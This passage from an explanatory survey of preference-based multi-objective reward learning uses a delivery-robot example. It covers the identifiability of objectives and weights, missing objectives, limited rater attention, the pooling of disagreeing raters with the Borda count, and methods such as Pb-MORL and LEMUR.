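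The robot's policy has to change whenever the weights do. Retraining with ordinary policy gradients can move the policy off the Pareto front, which makes learning unstable. The method therefore adds a term to each update that points along the front from the current policy. It alternates between fitting the weights and updating the policy.

In two simulated tasks, unlocking a door and opening a window, the robot nearly matched the success rate of one trained with an expert's reward. It also learned faster than one trained with Text2Reward, an earlier method in which a language model writes the reward. On a cabinet-opening task, it did better than the one trained with the expert's reward. However, success rates measure whether the robot completes the task, not whether it balances the objectives the way people wanted.

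### What the known rewards contribute

Known rewards describe every option in the same terms, including options that nobody has compared. The customer said only that they preferred B to A and to D, but with the table the robot can work out that they would also prefer B to C and E, which it could not infer from those two answers alone.

Known rewards also make it possible to plan for any weights. Once Hwang and colleagues have the five weights, their policy can use them without further training. Shao and colleagues' algorithm must plan for different weights while it is still learning the user's, to construct the policies used in its queries.

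Finally, knowing the rewards makes errors easier to detect. If no weights fit a customer's answers, either the customer has made a mistake or the model is wrong. A flexible reward model can assign almost any utility to any option, so it is much less likely to reveal such a conflict. Because there are only a few weights to learn, a few dozen answers, or even five, can be enough, while Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons to teach simulated robots without a known reward.

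### When an objective is missing

These advantages depend on the list of objectives being complete. Suppose the customer also cares about quietness and weights speed, safety and quietness equally. Policy C scores 8 for quietness and the others score 3. The customer's utilities are then 6.5 for C, 5.33 for B, 4.67 for A and D, and 3.67 for E. The customer still prefers B to A and to D, and both answers fit the two-objective model perfectly. A robot that models only speed and safety therefore chooses B, even though the customer likes C best.

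Asking about B and C would expose the problem. Preferring C means that w is below one third, which contradicts the earlier finding that it is above 0.4. But a non-linear utility for speed and safety, or a careless answer, could also cause this contradiction. A consistent preference for E over B would be stronger evidence of a missing objective, because E is worse on both listed objectives and no utility that increases with both could explain the choice. Algorithms that show people only Pareto-optimal options cannot collect this evidence, because they leave out E.

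A missing objective can also distort the weights without causing any contradiction. If the safer policies were always quieter, the fitted weight on safety would include the customer's wish for quiet. The robot's predictions would be right until someone introduced a policy that was safe but loud.

The harm can be much greater when an agent can do more than choose among five policies. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an agent that divides limited resources among several attributes, only some of which appear in its objective. They prove that if the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a listed one. The result holds for any continuous objective that rises with every listed attribute, so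 better estimates of the weights would not prevent this outcome.

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If the recommender maximizes only the sum of the first two, and no attribute can fall below zero, it gives those two about 7.07 each and the others nothing, for a total of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, overall utility rose at first and then fell below its starting level, so early results would have been reassuring. They also prove that the loss can be unlimited if an attribute left out of the objective can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot make up for it. In their model, a person can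 avoid this outcome by continuing to revise which attributes the objective includes as the agent works.

To revise the list, someone has to notice that it is incomplete. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, point out that ordinary inference asks which weights are correct, and not whether any are. Their robot also estimates a number β, which measures how well its listed objectives explain what a person does. For comparisons, the corresponding formula would be

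$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(\beta\,\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{V}^i-\mathbf{V}^j)\big),$$

with the length of **w** fixed. If β is zero, the listed objectives have no bearing on the answers, and the person might as well be tossing a coin.

In one of their examples, a robot arm carries a cup, with objectives for moving efficiently, staying close to the table and avoiding a laptop. When a person demonstrated staying close to the table a little clumsily, the robot inferred the right weights and a fairly high β. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which was not one of the robot's objectives, the robot assigned most of the probability to the lowest values of β and favoured no particular weights. It could then ask for clarification or ignore the input.

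*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier version of this work, found that such a robot learned fewer unintended lessons from corrections it couldn't explain. But a low β doesn't show which objective is missing. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a robot can mistake a missing objective for slight noise, especially if it has many listed objectives that could explain the input. The customer who wants quiet is an example, since the first two answers fit perfectly.

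A person teaching a robot may neglect one of the known objectives. Someone guiding a robot arm that holds a knife, for example, may concentrate on avoiding the stove and forget to keep the blade away from people. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use statistical patterns in the demonstrations to identify the neglected objectives. The robot discards what it inferred about the weights of those objectives, keeps what it inferred about the others, and asks for comparisons that focus on the neglected ones. In simulations with one or two neglected objectives, this improved the reward after five questions by an average of 13% compared with a standard method of choosing questions.

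In a study with 12 participants, telling people which feature the robot was unsure about improved the results further, although the researchers had given the robot the correct list of neglected features. When a simulated user had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but the results later declined because answers about that feature alone did not show how to balance it against the others. The robot chooses its questions from a list of candidate features, so it could not ask the delivery customer about noise unless someone had included noise in the list.

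## Why comparisons alone do not determine objectives or weights

Suppose the delivery robot's designers no longer have the table of speed and safety values, only recordings of deliveries and a customer's answers about which delivery was better. They hope to learn from these answers how fast and how safe each delivery was, and how much each quality matters to the customer. Even unlimited answers from a customer who fitted the Bradley–Terry model perfectly would not be enough to determine all this.

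### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The chance that a customer prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between their utilities. This is the Bradley–Terry model.
2. The customer's utility for an option is a weighted sum of its objectives, **w**·**R**, where **R** is the list of the option's values on each objective.
3. Different objectives with different weights can have the same weighted sum. Take any invertible matrix M, which is a matrix whose effect another matrix, M⁻¹, can undo. Replace the objectives **R** with M**R**, and the weights **w** with (Mᵀ)⁻¹**w**, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. Then

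$$\left((M^{\top})^{-1}\mathbf{w}\right)\cdot(M\mathbf{R}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}M^{-1}M\,\mathbf{R} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{R}.$$

The old and new versions therefore give every option the same utility and every possible answer the same probability. No number of comparisons can distinguish the two versions, so comparisons alone determine neither the objectives nor the weights.

Comparisons don't determine the number of objectives either. A single objective equal to the customer's utility, with a weight of 1, fits the customer's answers just as well.

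*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of answers is enough to infer a reward that leads to equivalent behaviour. A customer's total utility can be identifiable in this sense even though its division into objectives and weights remains unknown.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) treats each user's reward as a weighted sum of several base reward functions, and learns the functions and the weights together from many users' comparisons. During training, either the weights or the function values tended to become very large. The researchers traced this to the invertible matrix in premise 3 and added a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The penalty discourages extreme scales, but it is the same for every rotated version of the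 solution, because rotating the base functions and the weights together doesn't change the size of the weights.

### Two rewrites of the robot's objectives

Suppose the customer weights speed and safety equally. The table shows the original objectives and two alternatives that produce exactly the same utilities.

| Policy | Utility | Original | Rescaled | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | (10, 1) | (6.25, 2.5) | (6.4, 4.6) |
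| B | 6.5 | (7, 6) | (4.375, 15) | (6.6, 6.4) |
| C | 5.75 | (4, 7.5) | (2.5, 18.75) | (5.4, 6.1) |
| D | 5.5 | (1, 10) | (0.625, 25) | (4.6, 6.4) |
| E | 4 | (3, 5) | (1.875, 12.5) | (3.8, 4.2) |
| Weights | | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The rescaled version multiplies speed by 0.625 and safety by 2.5. To keep the utilities the same, the weights must change to 0.5/0.625 = 0.8 and 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. Policy B, for example, still has a utility of 0.8 × 4.375 + 0.2 × 15 = 6.5. Someone who looked only at the weights would conclude that this customer cares four times as much about speed as about safety. Other choices of scale can produce any weight on speed strictly between 0 and 1.

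Mixing the objectives can change which policies are Pareto-optimal, while rescaling them can't, because multiplying an objective by a positive number preserves the order of its values. In the mixed version, the objectives are 0.6·speed + 0.4·safety and 0.4·speed + 0.6·safety. The weights are still equal and every comparison has the same probability as before. But B is now at least as good as every other policy on both objectives, and better on at least one, so the Pareto front shrinks from A, B, C and D to B alone.

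The front can also grow. If the objectives are 3·speed − 2·safety and 3·safety − 2·speed, equal weights again give the original utilities. Policy B is now at (9, 4) and E is at (−1, 9), so B no longer dominates E, and all five deterministic policies are Pareto-optimal.

Policy B stays on the front in every version with positive weights because it has the highest utility. Whether the other four policies are on the front depends on which objectives the designers adopt, and this customer's answers give them no reason to prefer one version to another.

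### When the total utility is enough

For one customer with fixed wishes, the robot doesn't need the objectives. It only needs to choose B, which has the highest utility in every version, and an ordinary reward model with a single output is enough for that.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much comparisons determine about such a single reward in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If people compare pieces of behaviour of any length and follow the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited answers determine the reward for every step that is possible in the environment. If people compare only complete runs from the start, some ambiguity remains. For example, the designers could add reward when the robot enters a corridor and subtract it when the robot leaves, with an adjustment for discounting, without changing the differences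 between the totals for complete runs. This ambiguity doesn't change which policy is best.

These results depend on people making mistakes. How often a customer picks the worse option shows how close the two options are. A customer who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of the options. If such a customer preferred a return of 10 to one of 6, and 6 to 1, the robot still couldn't tell whether a guaranteed 6 was better than an even chance of 10 or 1. The reward may also fail in a new environment, because steps that used to be impossible may become possible, and the customer's answers did not determine the rewards for those steps.

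Separate objectives matter once the customer's wishes change. Suppose the customer asks the robot to raise the weight on safety to 0.7. With the original objectives, the robot switches from B to D. With the mixed objectives, it keeps choosing B, because B is best for every choice of weights. With the rescaled objectives, the robot would choose D instead of B even with equal weights.

Adikari and colleagues point out that a comparison made under one set of weights constrains only one combination of the objectives. One customer's answers therefore can't show what a customer with other weights would want. Answers from several customers help if the records show who gave each answer. Suppose one customer puts 0.8 of the weight on speed and another puts 0.2. The mixed objectives from the table could reproduce the first customer's utility only with weights of 2 and −1, so a rule against negative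 weights excludes them. But if each objective contained 20% or less of the other, both customers' weights would remain non-negative, so the rule would still allow a range of objectives.

We can predict a new customer's choices without knowing which set of base functions is right. Any set that can reproduce everyone's utility is enough, because we can fit the new customer's weights to it. Shenfeld and colleagues estimated each new user's weights from only 10 to 20 answers, and real users preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. This shows that the weighted sums were useful, but not that each base function measured something a person would recognise.

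That distinction matters when someone has to inspect the trade-off. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) says that its learned base functions score distinct styles, such as conciseness or formality, and that a user's weights give the relative importance of each. A good fit to the comparisons doesn't justify this reading. An auditor checking how much a robot prioritized safety could find 0.5 or 0.2 in the table above, depending on which version the training produced.

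### Fixed units, named objectives and known features

One possible repair is to fix the units with swing weighting, a decision analysis technique in which people judge how much a stated improvement on each criterion is worth. *Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020), for example, asks which improvement from "average" to "top 10%" matters most, gives it a provisional weight of 100%, and measures the others against it. For the robot, moving from the worst to the best speed in the table adds 4.5 to the utility in both the original and the rescaled versions, and so does moving from the worst to the best safety. Asking about these improvements would therefore remove the apparent difference between weights of 0.5 and 0.8. But it wouldn't rule out the mixed version, whose objectives can have fixed units too. Swing weighting also requires people to already understand safety as an objective,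 because they have to know what an improvement in safety alone looks like.

Naming the objectives doesn't help identify them unless the names affect the data. An engineer could label the first output of a reward model "speed" when it was actually 0.6·speed + 0.4·safety, and no comparison of overall quality would reveal the error. Asking customers which delivery was faster would constrain the speed output, but their answers are a different kind of data from comparisons of overall quality.

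Knowing the features solves the problem if they are the objectives themselves. Premise 3 then fails, because the designers can't replace **R** with M**R**, and only the weights remain to be fitted. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this approach to combine language models that each specialise in one reward. They infer a range of plausible weights from a user's choices and the known reward scores. In simulations that followed their assumptions, their 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons. These intervals are for each weight multiplied by a number that reflects how consistently the user answers, because the comparisons determine only the product. Dividing each product by the sum of the products recovers the weights' proportions.

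The known features are often more basic than the objectives. The designers might record the robot's distance from people, its acceleration and its travel time without knowing how these combine into "safety". The comparisons then determine how much each feature contributes to the total utility, but not how to divide the features among objectives. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* proves a similar limit even when people can also say that two options are incomparable.

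*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) sets out to recover hidden reward vectors and gives conditions for identifying them, but its theorem covers only the easier problem of finding the weights for known objectives. It therefore doesn't show that comparisons determine the objectives. The paper estimates the weights by logistic regression on the differences between the options' value vectors, which requires knowing those vectors already. The theorem also assumes that these differences cover every direction. This assumption doesn't help to choose between candidate objectives, because if it holds for **R**, it also holds for M**R** for any invertible matrix M.

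### When people miss the difference

The comparisons so far have at least determined the total utility, but whether they do depends on how people answer. A customer who watches two deliveries may not notice that the robot nearly hit someone in one of them.

Xing (2026) models this in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. The model works with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of choosing one option divided by the probability of choosing the other. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference in utility. In Xing's model they are

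$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where Δ is the difference in utility that the person would report after taking in everything relevant. The multiplier β, which is never negative, measures how much of that difference gets the person's attention. The default η covers tendencies unrelated to the difference, such as favouring the first option or a familiar format. Both β and η may vary from pair to pair.

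If a customer chooses B over A 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1. Many combinations produce that number:

| Utility of B minus utility of A | Attention β | Default η | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

B may be slightly better, much better in a way that is hard to see, or worse but more appealing at first glance. Xing proves that for any utilities and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed probabilities exactly. Without defaults, any utilities that put each compared pair in the observed order still fit, given suitable levels of attention. Neither a larger reward model nor more answers of the same kind can resolve this ambiguity. Showing the clips in random order could remove a bias towards the first clip, but not a bias towards smooth-looking motion.

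An even split may therefore mean that two options are about equally good or that people can't see the difference. Xing worries most about the second possibility, because a fluent but subtly misleading chatbot answer may look as good as an honest one. More comparisons help only if people give some attention to what matters. The number needed to tell which option is better grows with 1/β², so halving that attention roughly quadruples the number.

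Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, options X, Y and Z have true utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose people barely notice X's advantages, so they choose X over Y and X over Z only 52.5% of the time each, but they easily see that Y is better than Z and choose it 62% of the time. The majority picks the better option in every pair, yet a Bradley–Terry model gives X a score of about 0.27, Y about 0.33 and Z zero, which ranks Y first. Under the model, the log-odds of X over Z should equal those of X over Y plus those of Y over Z, or 0.6, but they are only 0.1. No set of scores can fit all three comparisons, and the best-fitting scores put Y above X because Y beats Z by a wider margin.

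Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. No single set of scores could represent 4.2% of the voting pattern, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone. The excess was statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small. Limited attention could have caused it, but so could pooling votes from many people asking about many topics.

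### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose half the robot's customers put 0.8 of the weight on speed and the other half put 0.2 on it. Each customer's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the designers pool all the answers without recording who gave them.

| Policy | Utility for the speed group | Utility for the safety group | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.2 | 2.8 | 49% |
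| B | 6.8 | 6.2 | 66% |
| C | 4.7 | 6.8 | 56% |
| D | 2.8 | 8.2 | 52% |
| E | 3.4 | 4.6 | 26% |

Suppose the designers have the true speed and safety values and an equal number of comparisons for every pair. With unlimited data, the fitted weight on speed is about 0.49, which matches no one's actual weight. The model ranks B first, although the speed group's favourite is A and the safety group's is D. The safety group also prefers C to B.

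Pooling the answers makes the disagreement between the groups look like noise. When the designers ask about A and D, customers in each group choose their favourite more than 99% of the time, but the pooled answers split evenly, as they would if every customer were indifferent between the two. The fitted weights sum to about 0.59 before the designers rescale them to sum to one, whereas each customer's own weights sum to one. The smaller sum represents the firm but opposite opinions of the two groups as the answers of one hesitant customer.

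B is a reasonable compromise, since its average utility across the two groups is 6.5, the highest of the five. But if the robot could use A for the speed group and D for the safety group, the average would be 8.2. We can't tell from the pooled weight that this improvement is available.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the general problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the identity of the person answering, the objective that person had in mind, or something only the person could see. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model combines the answers across hidden contexts according to a voting rule called the Borda count.

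An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another option, as in the last column of the table. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give each option any score. The proof is short. If option a has score $s_a$ and people prefer it to b with probability p(a, b), the best-fitting scores satisfy

$$\sum_{b\neq a} \sigma(s_a - s_b) = \sum_{b\neq a} p(a,b) \quad\text{for every option } a.$$

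Each option's predicted wins must equal its actual wins. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the order of the scores must match the order of the actual wins. In their review of later work, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace this equation to Zermelo. He and several later researchers assumed the Bradley–Terry model was true, but the newer result holds even when it is false.

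The Borda count can rank responses differently than average utility does. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gives college admissions advice, mostly to students from high-income families. These students would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, but low-income students would find the information very valuable. Mentioning the grant has the higher average utility but loses most comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

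The ranking learned from comparisons matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every option's utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The problem is therefore a limit of the data, not just of the Bradley–Terry model. Giving extreme preferences less influence isn't always bad, since some people who hold them want dangerous things.

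People may also gain by answering dishonestly. If everyone in the robot's safety group claimed to prefer C, D and E to B every time, B's share of wins would fall from 66% to 50% and C's would rise from 56% to 61%. A model that fits a separate score to each policy would then rank C first, and the safety group really does prefer C to B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of mixing two objectives, using chatbot comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They measured how often a reward model scored a harmful response higher than a safe one on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The rate was 52.4% for a model trained on the helpfulness data, 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness data, and 25.1% for one trained on both.

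Their remedy is a model that predicts a range of utilities for each response instead of one number. A wide range suggests that the raters used different criteria. In one version of the model, the responses explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. In another version, scoring each response by the low end of its range cut the rate of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. So the method can detect a conflict without labels, but it doesn't identify which objectives conflict or how the raters weight them.

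### Other ways to combine the answers

Researchers have since questioned whether the Borda count is a good way to settle disagreements. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours widely acceptable options over those that some people love and others hate. This protects people from results they strongly oppose, but can also favour bland responses.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five voters. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. If an option gets one point each time a voter prefers it to another option, red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although most voters like blue best. Without green on the list, blue would win by three votes to two. Adding near-duplicates can also change the result. If the list had three more shades of blue, and voters were evenly split between any two shades, each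 blue would get 13.5 points and red 13. Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious problem for language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways.

A maximal lottery avoids some of these problems. It assigns the options probabilities such that no other lottery beats it on average. In the colour example it always chooses blue, and when majority preferences form a cycle it divides the probability among several options. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead proposes policies that reflect each group's share of the population, arguing that a single winner can't represent a lack of consensus.

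Reward models that generalise to new options can also rank two responses in the opposite order to the one every rater prefers. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that this can happen when rewards are weighted sums of known features. In such cases, the fitted weights are not a blend of the raters' own weights, since any blend would respect a unanimous preference. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that giving some comparisons more influence in the Bradley–Terry loss can prevent this failure.

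A better voting rule can't recover information missing from the comparisons. If each rater answers only one question, an even split between A and D could mean that everyone is indifferent or that there are two opposed camps. A second answer from the same person can distinguish these cases. If the designers asked each of the robot's customers about A and D twice, about 99% would give the same answer both times, compared with half if everyone were indifferent.

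Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences, if utilities are weighted sums of known features and some further conditions hold. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), by contrast, cites a result that pairwise answers can't identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. The two results make different assumptions about what the data contain and how people's utilities are structured. For the robot's designers, the easiest improvement is to record which customer gave each answer. Methods that learn a separate reward for each rater also need this information.

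## Methods that learn the objectives from labelled comparisons

To learn speed and safety as separate objectives, the delivery robot's designers need more than a record of which deliveries customers preferred. They could label each comparison with the weights they told the customer to apply, the customer's identity, or the quality they asked about. These labels rule out many of the alternative objectives that unlabelled comparisons allow, but they require more from the teacher, the person or program that answers the questions.

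### Answers under stated weights

In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ni Mu and colleagues give the teacher a set of weights with every question. The same two clips can come up several times with different weights. Their method, Pb-MORL, trains a network to predict a reward vector for each step of a clip. If $\hat{\mathbf{R}}_i$ is the discounted sum of these vectors over clip i, the predicted chance that the teacher prefers clip i to clip j is

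$$P(i \succ j \mid \mathbf{w}) = \sigma\big(\mathbf{w}\cdot(\hat{\mathbf{R}}_i - \hat{\mathbf{R}}_j)\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, but **w** is now part of the data.

Suppose a customer compares B with A, first with 0.8 of the weight on speed and then with 0.2. B has 3 units less speed and 5 units more safety, so the weighted differences are −1.4 and 3.4. The customer picks B about 20% of the time in the first case and 97% in the second. From these percentages, the designers can work back to −1.4 and 3.4 and solve two equations for the two unknown differences:

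$$0.8x + 0.2y = -1.4, \qquad 0.2x + 0.8y = 3.4.$$

The solution is x = −3 and y = 5, the true differences in speed and safety. The mixed objectives, 0.6·speed + 0.4·safety and 0.4·speed + 0.6·safety, fit every answer at equal weights, but they predict 63% instead of 20% in the first case. With m objectives, the designers need answers under at least m sets of weights, none of which is a linear combination of the others.

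However, stated weights stop the algorithm from rescaling or mixing the objectives only if the teacher already has fixed units in mind, because putting 0.8 of the weight on speed requires knowing what a unit of speed and a unit of safety are. If a teacher thinks of safety in units half the size of the designers' units, the answers will fit a safety reward twice as large.

Mu and colleagues prove four theorems about a teacher who can compare any two clips under any weights without contradictions. The first two concern a search that uses the answers to find the best policy for each weighting. It yields only Pareto-optimal policies, and it finds the whole front if the front has no dents. (Zero weights are an exception, since they can let in policies that are only weakly Pareto-optimal.)

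The third theorem covers fronts with dents. The designers ask about one objective at a time, which is the same as giving it all the weight, and discard any policy that loses to another on every objective. Customers would say that B is both faster and safer than E, so the designers discard E. They keep C because no other deterministic policy beats it on both objectives. People also find these questions much easier to answer than questions about a weight of 0.8. The fourth theorem is that if the learned reward reproduces all the teacher's answers, maximizing it gives the policy the teacher wants for each weighting.

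None of the theorems gives the number of answers an agent needs in practice. Comparing every pair of policies is impossible for a robot with 10⁴⁷ policies. The clips also have to be long enough to represent whole runs. With a discount factor of 0.99, weighted rewards of at most 1 per step and returns that differ by at least 1, the paper's formula requires clips of about 530 steps, but its experiments used clips of 3 to 10 steps.

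### Beating an agent trained on the true rewards

Pb-MORL trains its policy by passing the learned reward vectors to envelope Q-learning. Each round of questions covers 300 pairs of clips under 10 weightings each, which gives 3,000 answers. In the experiments, the answers came from a scripted teacher, a program that added up the true rewards in each clip, applied the stated weights and chose the clip with the higher total.

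Mu and colleagues compared Pb-MORL with envelope Q-learning trained directly on the true rewards. In Deep Sea Treasure, the two had about the same expected utility. In the fruit tree task, Pb-MORL matched envelope Q-learning's expected utility and had a higher hypervolume. Pb-MORL had a lower hypervolume in a task where an agent gathers gold and gems while avoiding enemies, possibly because the reward model was inaccurate about rare events.

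On two other tasks, Pb-MORL had a higher expected utility than the agent trained on the true rewards. One task was to run an energy store while limiting both electricity costs and the number of discharges. The other was to drive a car on a three-lane highway, with objectives for speed, keeping right and avoiding collisions.

The scripted teacher computes its answers from the true rewards, so the answers add no information to them. The researchers also measured expected utility with the true rewards, so no agent could beat one that had fully optimized those rewards. The agent trained on the true rewards must have fallen short of the best policies.

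On the highway, its performance rose, fell sharply and then slowly recovered. Mu and colleagues suggest that it first learned to drive fast and had to explore again once collisions began to reduce its reward. They say preferences emphasize relative merits, such as safe overtaking being better than aggressive overtaking. But the scripted teacher ranks the two kinds of overtaking by the same weighted sum that the other agent receives.

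A more plausible explanation is that the learned reward is easier for the agent to learn from. The reward model only has to match the totals for clips of three or six steps, so it can spread the penalty for a crash over the risky driving that preceded it, giving the agent an earlier signal. The scale of the learned rewards may also happen to suit the algorithm's settings. Training an agent on a smoothed or rescaled copy of the true rewards would test both ideas. For now, the result is weak evidence that preferences describe a task better than its rewards do.

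### A separate reward for each teacher

Adikari and colleagues mainly use a different label, the identity of the teacher. Their method, LEMUR, treats each teacher's utility as one objective and fits a separate reward model to that teacher's answers. If one customer gives speed a weight of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, the robot learns two objectives: 0.8·speed + 0.2·safety and 0.2·speed + 0.8·safety.

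This avoids pooling the answers of people who disagree. The algorithm can't mix the two objectives either, because each has to fit one person's answers. But neither objective is speed or safety, so an auditor could not tell from the scores how safe a policy is.

LEMUR begins with 50,000 to 100,000 steps of exploration, depending on the task. The agent receives a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, which fills its memory with varied behaviour for teachers to compare.

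The second stage fits the reward models. LEMUR assumes that the environment has several hidden rewards, such as forward speed and energy cost, and that each teacher weights them according to a fixed profile. The teacher's reward model predicts every hidden reward separately. Since answers under a single set of weights would constrain only one combination of these rewards, LEMUR varies the weights from question to question, drawing them from a distribution centred on the teacher's profile:

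$$\boldsymbol{\omega}^{(n)} \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\kappa\,\boldsymbol{\omega}_j).$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\omega}_j$ is teacher j's profile, $\boldsymbol{\omega}^{(n)}$ is the set of weights for question n, and κ controls how closely the weights cluster around the profile. The experiments used κ = 30. If a teacher's profile gives speed a weight of 0.6, the weight on speed would then fall between 0.51 and 0.69 for about two thirds of the questions.

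Such a narrow range determines the hidden rewards only loosely, but this matters little here because the policies use only the weighted sum of those rewards at the teacher's own profile. Adikari and colleagues also tried ordinary single-output reward models that ignored the profiles. The agent still learned good compromise policies, although its returns were somewhat lower and varied more. So LEMUR needs a record of who gave each answer, but it can work without the stated weights.

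In the third stage, the agent trains six policies, each with its own weights for the teachers. The policies share a memory of past steps, which they reuse many times. Whenever the reward models change, LEMUR relabels all the stored steps with new reward estimates. Otherwise, steps from early in training would keep reward estimates from a much cruder model. In an experiment with a simulated running robot, removing the relabelling reduced performance modestly, and removing the shared memory reduced it far more.

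The second and third stages then alternate, but all the questions use clips from the initial exploration, so the teachers never see what the trained policies do. LEMUR therefore lacks the safeguard used by Christiano and colleagues, who collected comparisons of the agent's current behaviour.

### Who chooses between the teachers

LEMUR sets the weights between teachers with an algorithm instead of learning them from feedback. The algorithm spreads the weights across the possible range and adjusts them to fill gaps in the Pareto front. LEMUR outputs six policies, and someone still has to choose one. Equal weights don't guarantee the two teachers equal influence, because their answers don't put their utilities on a common scale.

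Adikari and colleagues avoid this choice in their main evaluation. For each teacher, they record the best recent return from any of the six policies, so the two teachers' scores may come from different policies. LEMUR's scores were closer than those of the competing methods to the scores of an agent trained on the teachers' true utilities, but this doesn't show that any one policy satisfied both teachers.

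A further test did measure compromise, by scoring individual policies with two thirds of the weight on the worse-off teacher and one third on the other. On the running robot, LEMUR's best policy scored 4,886 and Pb-MORL's scored 3,313.

The next table compares the sets of policies the two methods found, with means and standard deviations over repeated training runs. Higher hypervolume and lower sparsity are better.

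| Task | Hypervolume, LEMUR | Hypervolume, Pb-MORL | Sparsity, LEMUR | Sparsity, Pb-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 11,000 ± 348 | 10,900 ± 574 | 3.1 ± 2.7 | 4.1 ± 1.4 |
| Hopping robot | 3.67 ± 0.28 million | 2.27 ± 0.03 million | 250 ± 6 | 1,068 ± 355 |
| Running robot | 48.6 ± 1.3 million | 49.0 ± 1.2 million | 3,002 ± 1,581 | 4,129 ± 2,826 |
| Closing a drawer | 2.40 ± 0.97 million | 3.03 ± 2.25 million | 429 ± 423 | 3,814 ± 3,619 |

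LEMUR's hypervolume was clearly higher than Pb-MORL's only on the hopping robot. On the other three tasks, the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other, and Pb-MORL had the higher mean on two. LEMUR's mean sparsity was lower on every task, but the ranges overlapped on all tasks except the hopping robot.

Pb-MORL was designed for one teacher, so Adikari and colleagues adapted it by pooling both teachers' answers. They attribute its weaker results to conflicting labels. But their simulated teachers apply different weights to the same hidden rewards, so the labels should not conflict for a model that is given the weights behind each answer. The pooled model's estimates correlated with the true utilities about as well as LEMUR's on the running robot (0.87 versus 0.86), but much less well on the hopping robot (0.52 versus 0.95). Conflicting labels alone may not explain the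 gap on the hopping robot.

LEMUR used 3,900 questions per teacher on the running robot, but 260 were enough for adequate policies. Clip length mattered more than the method of choosing clips. With 300 questions per teacher, single-step clips sped up learning at first, but 50-step clips produced better policies in the end.

### What scripted teachers can show

Nearly all this evidence comes from scripted teachers. These programs can answer thousands of questions almost instantly, and researchers can check the result against a known right answer. But scripted teachers also fit the method's assumptions perfectly. Their utility is a weighted sum of the true rewards, they apply the weights exactly, and they never overlook anything in a clip. Tests with them can show that a method recovers a weighted sum when one exists, but not that people's answers have this form.

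Researchers also choose how much the teachers disagree. For the running robot, one of LEMUR's teachers gave speed a weight of 0.6 and the other gave it 0.4. Two delivery customers with those weights could both accept policy B. Adikari and colleagues also tried weights as far apart as 0.9 and 0.1, and LEMUR still achieved more than 90% of the return of an agent trained on the teachers' true utilities.

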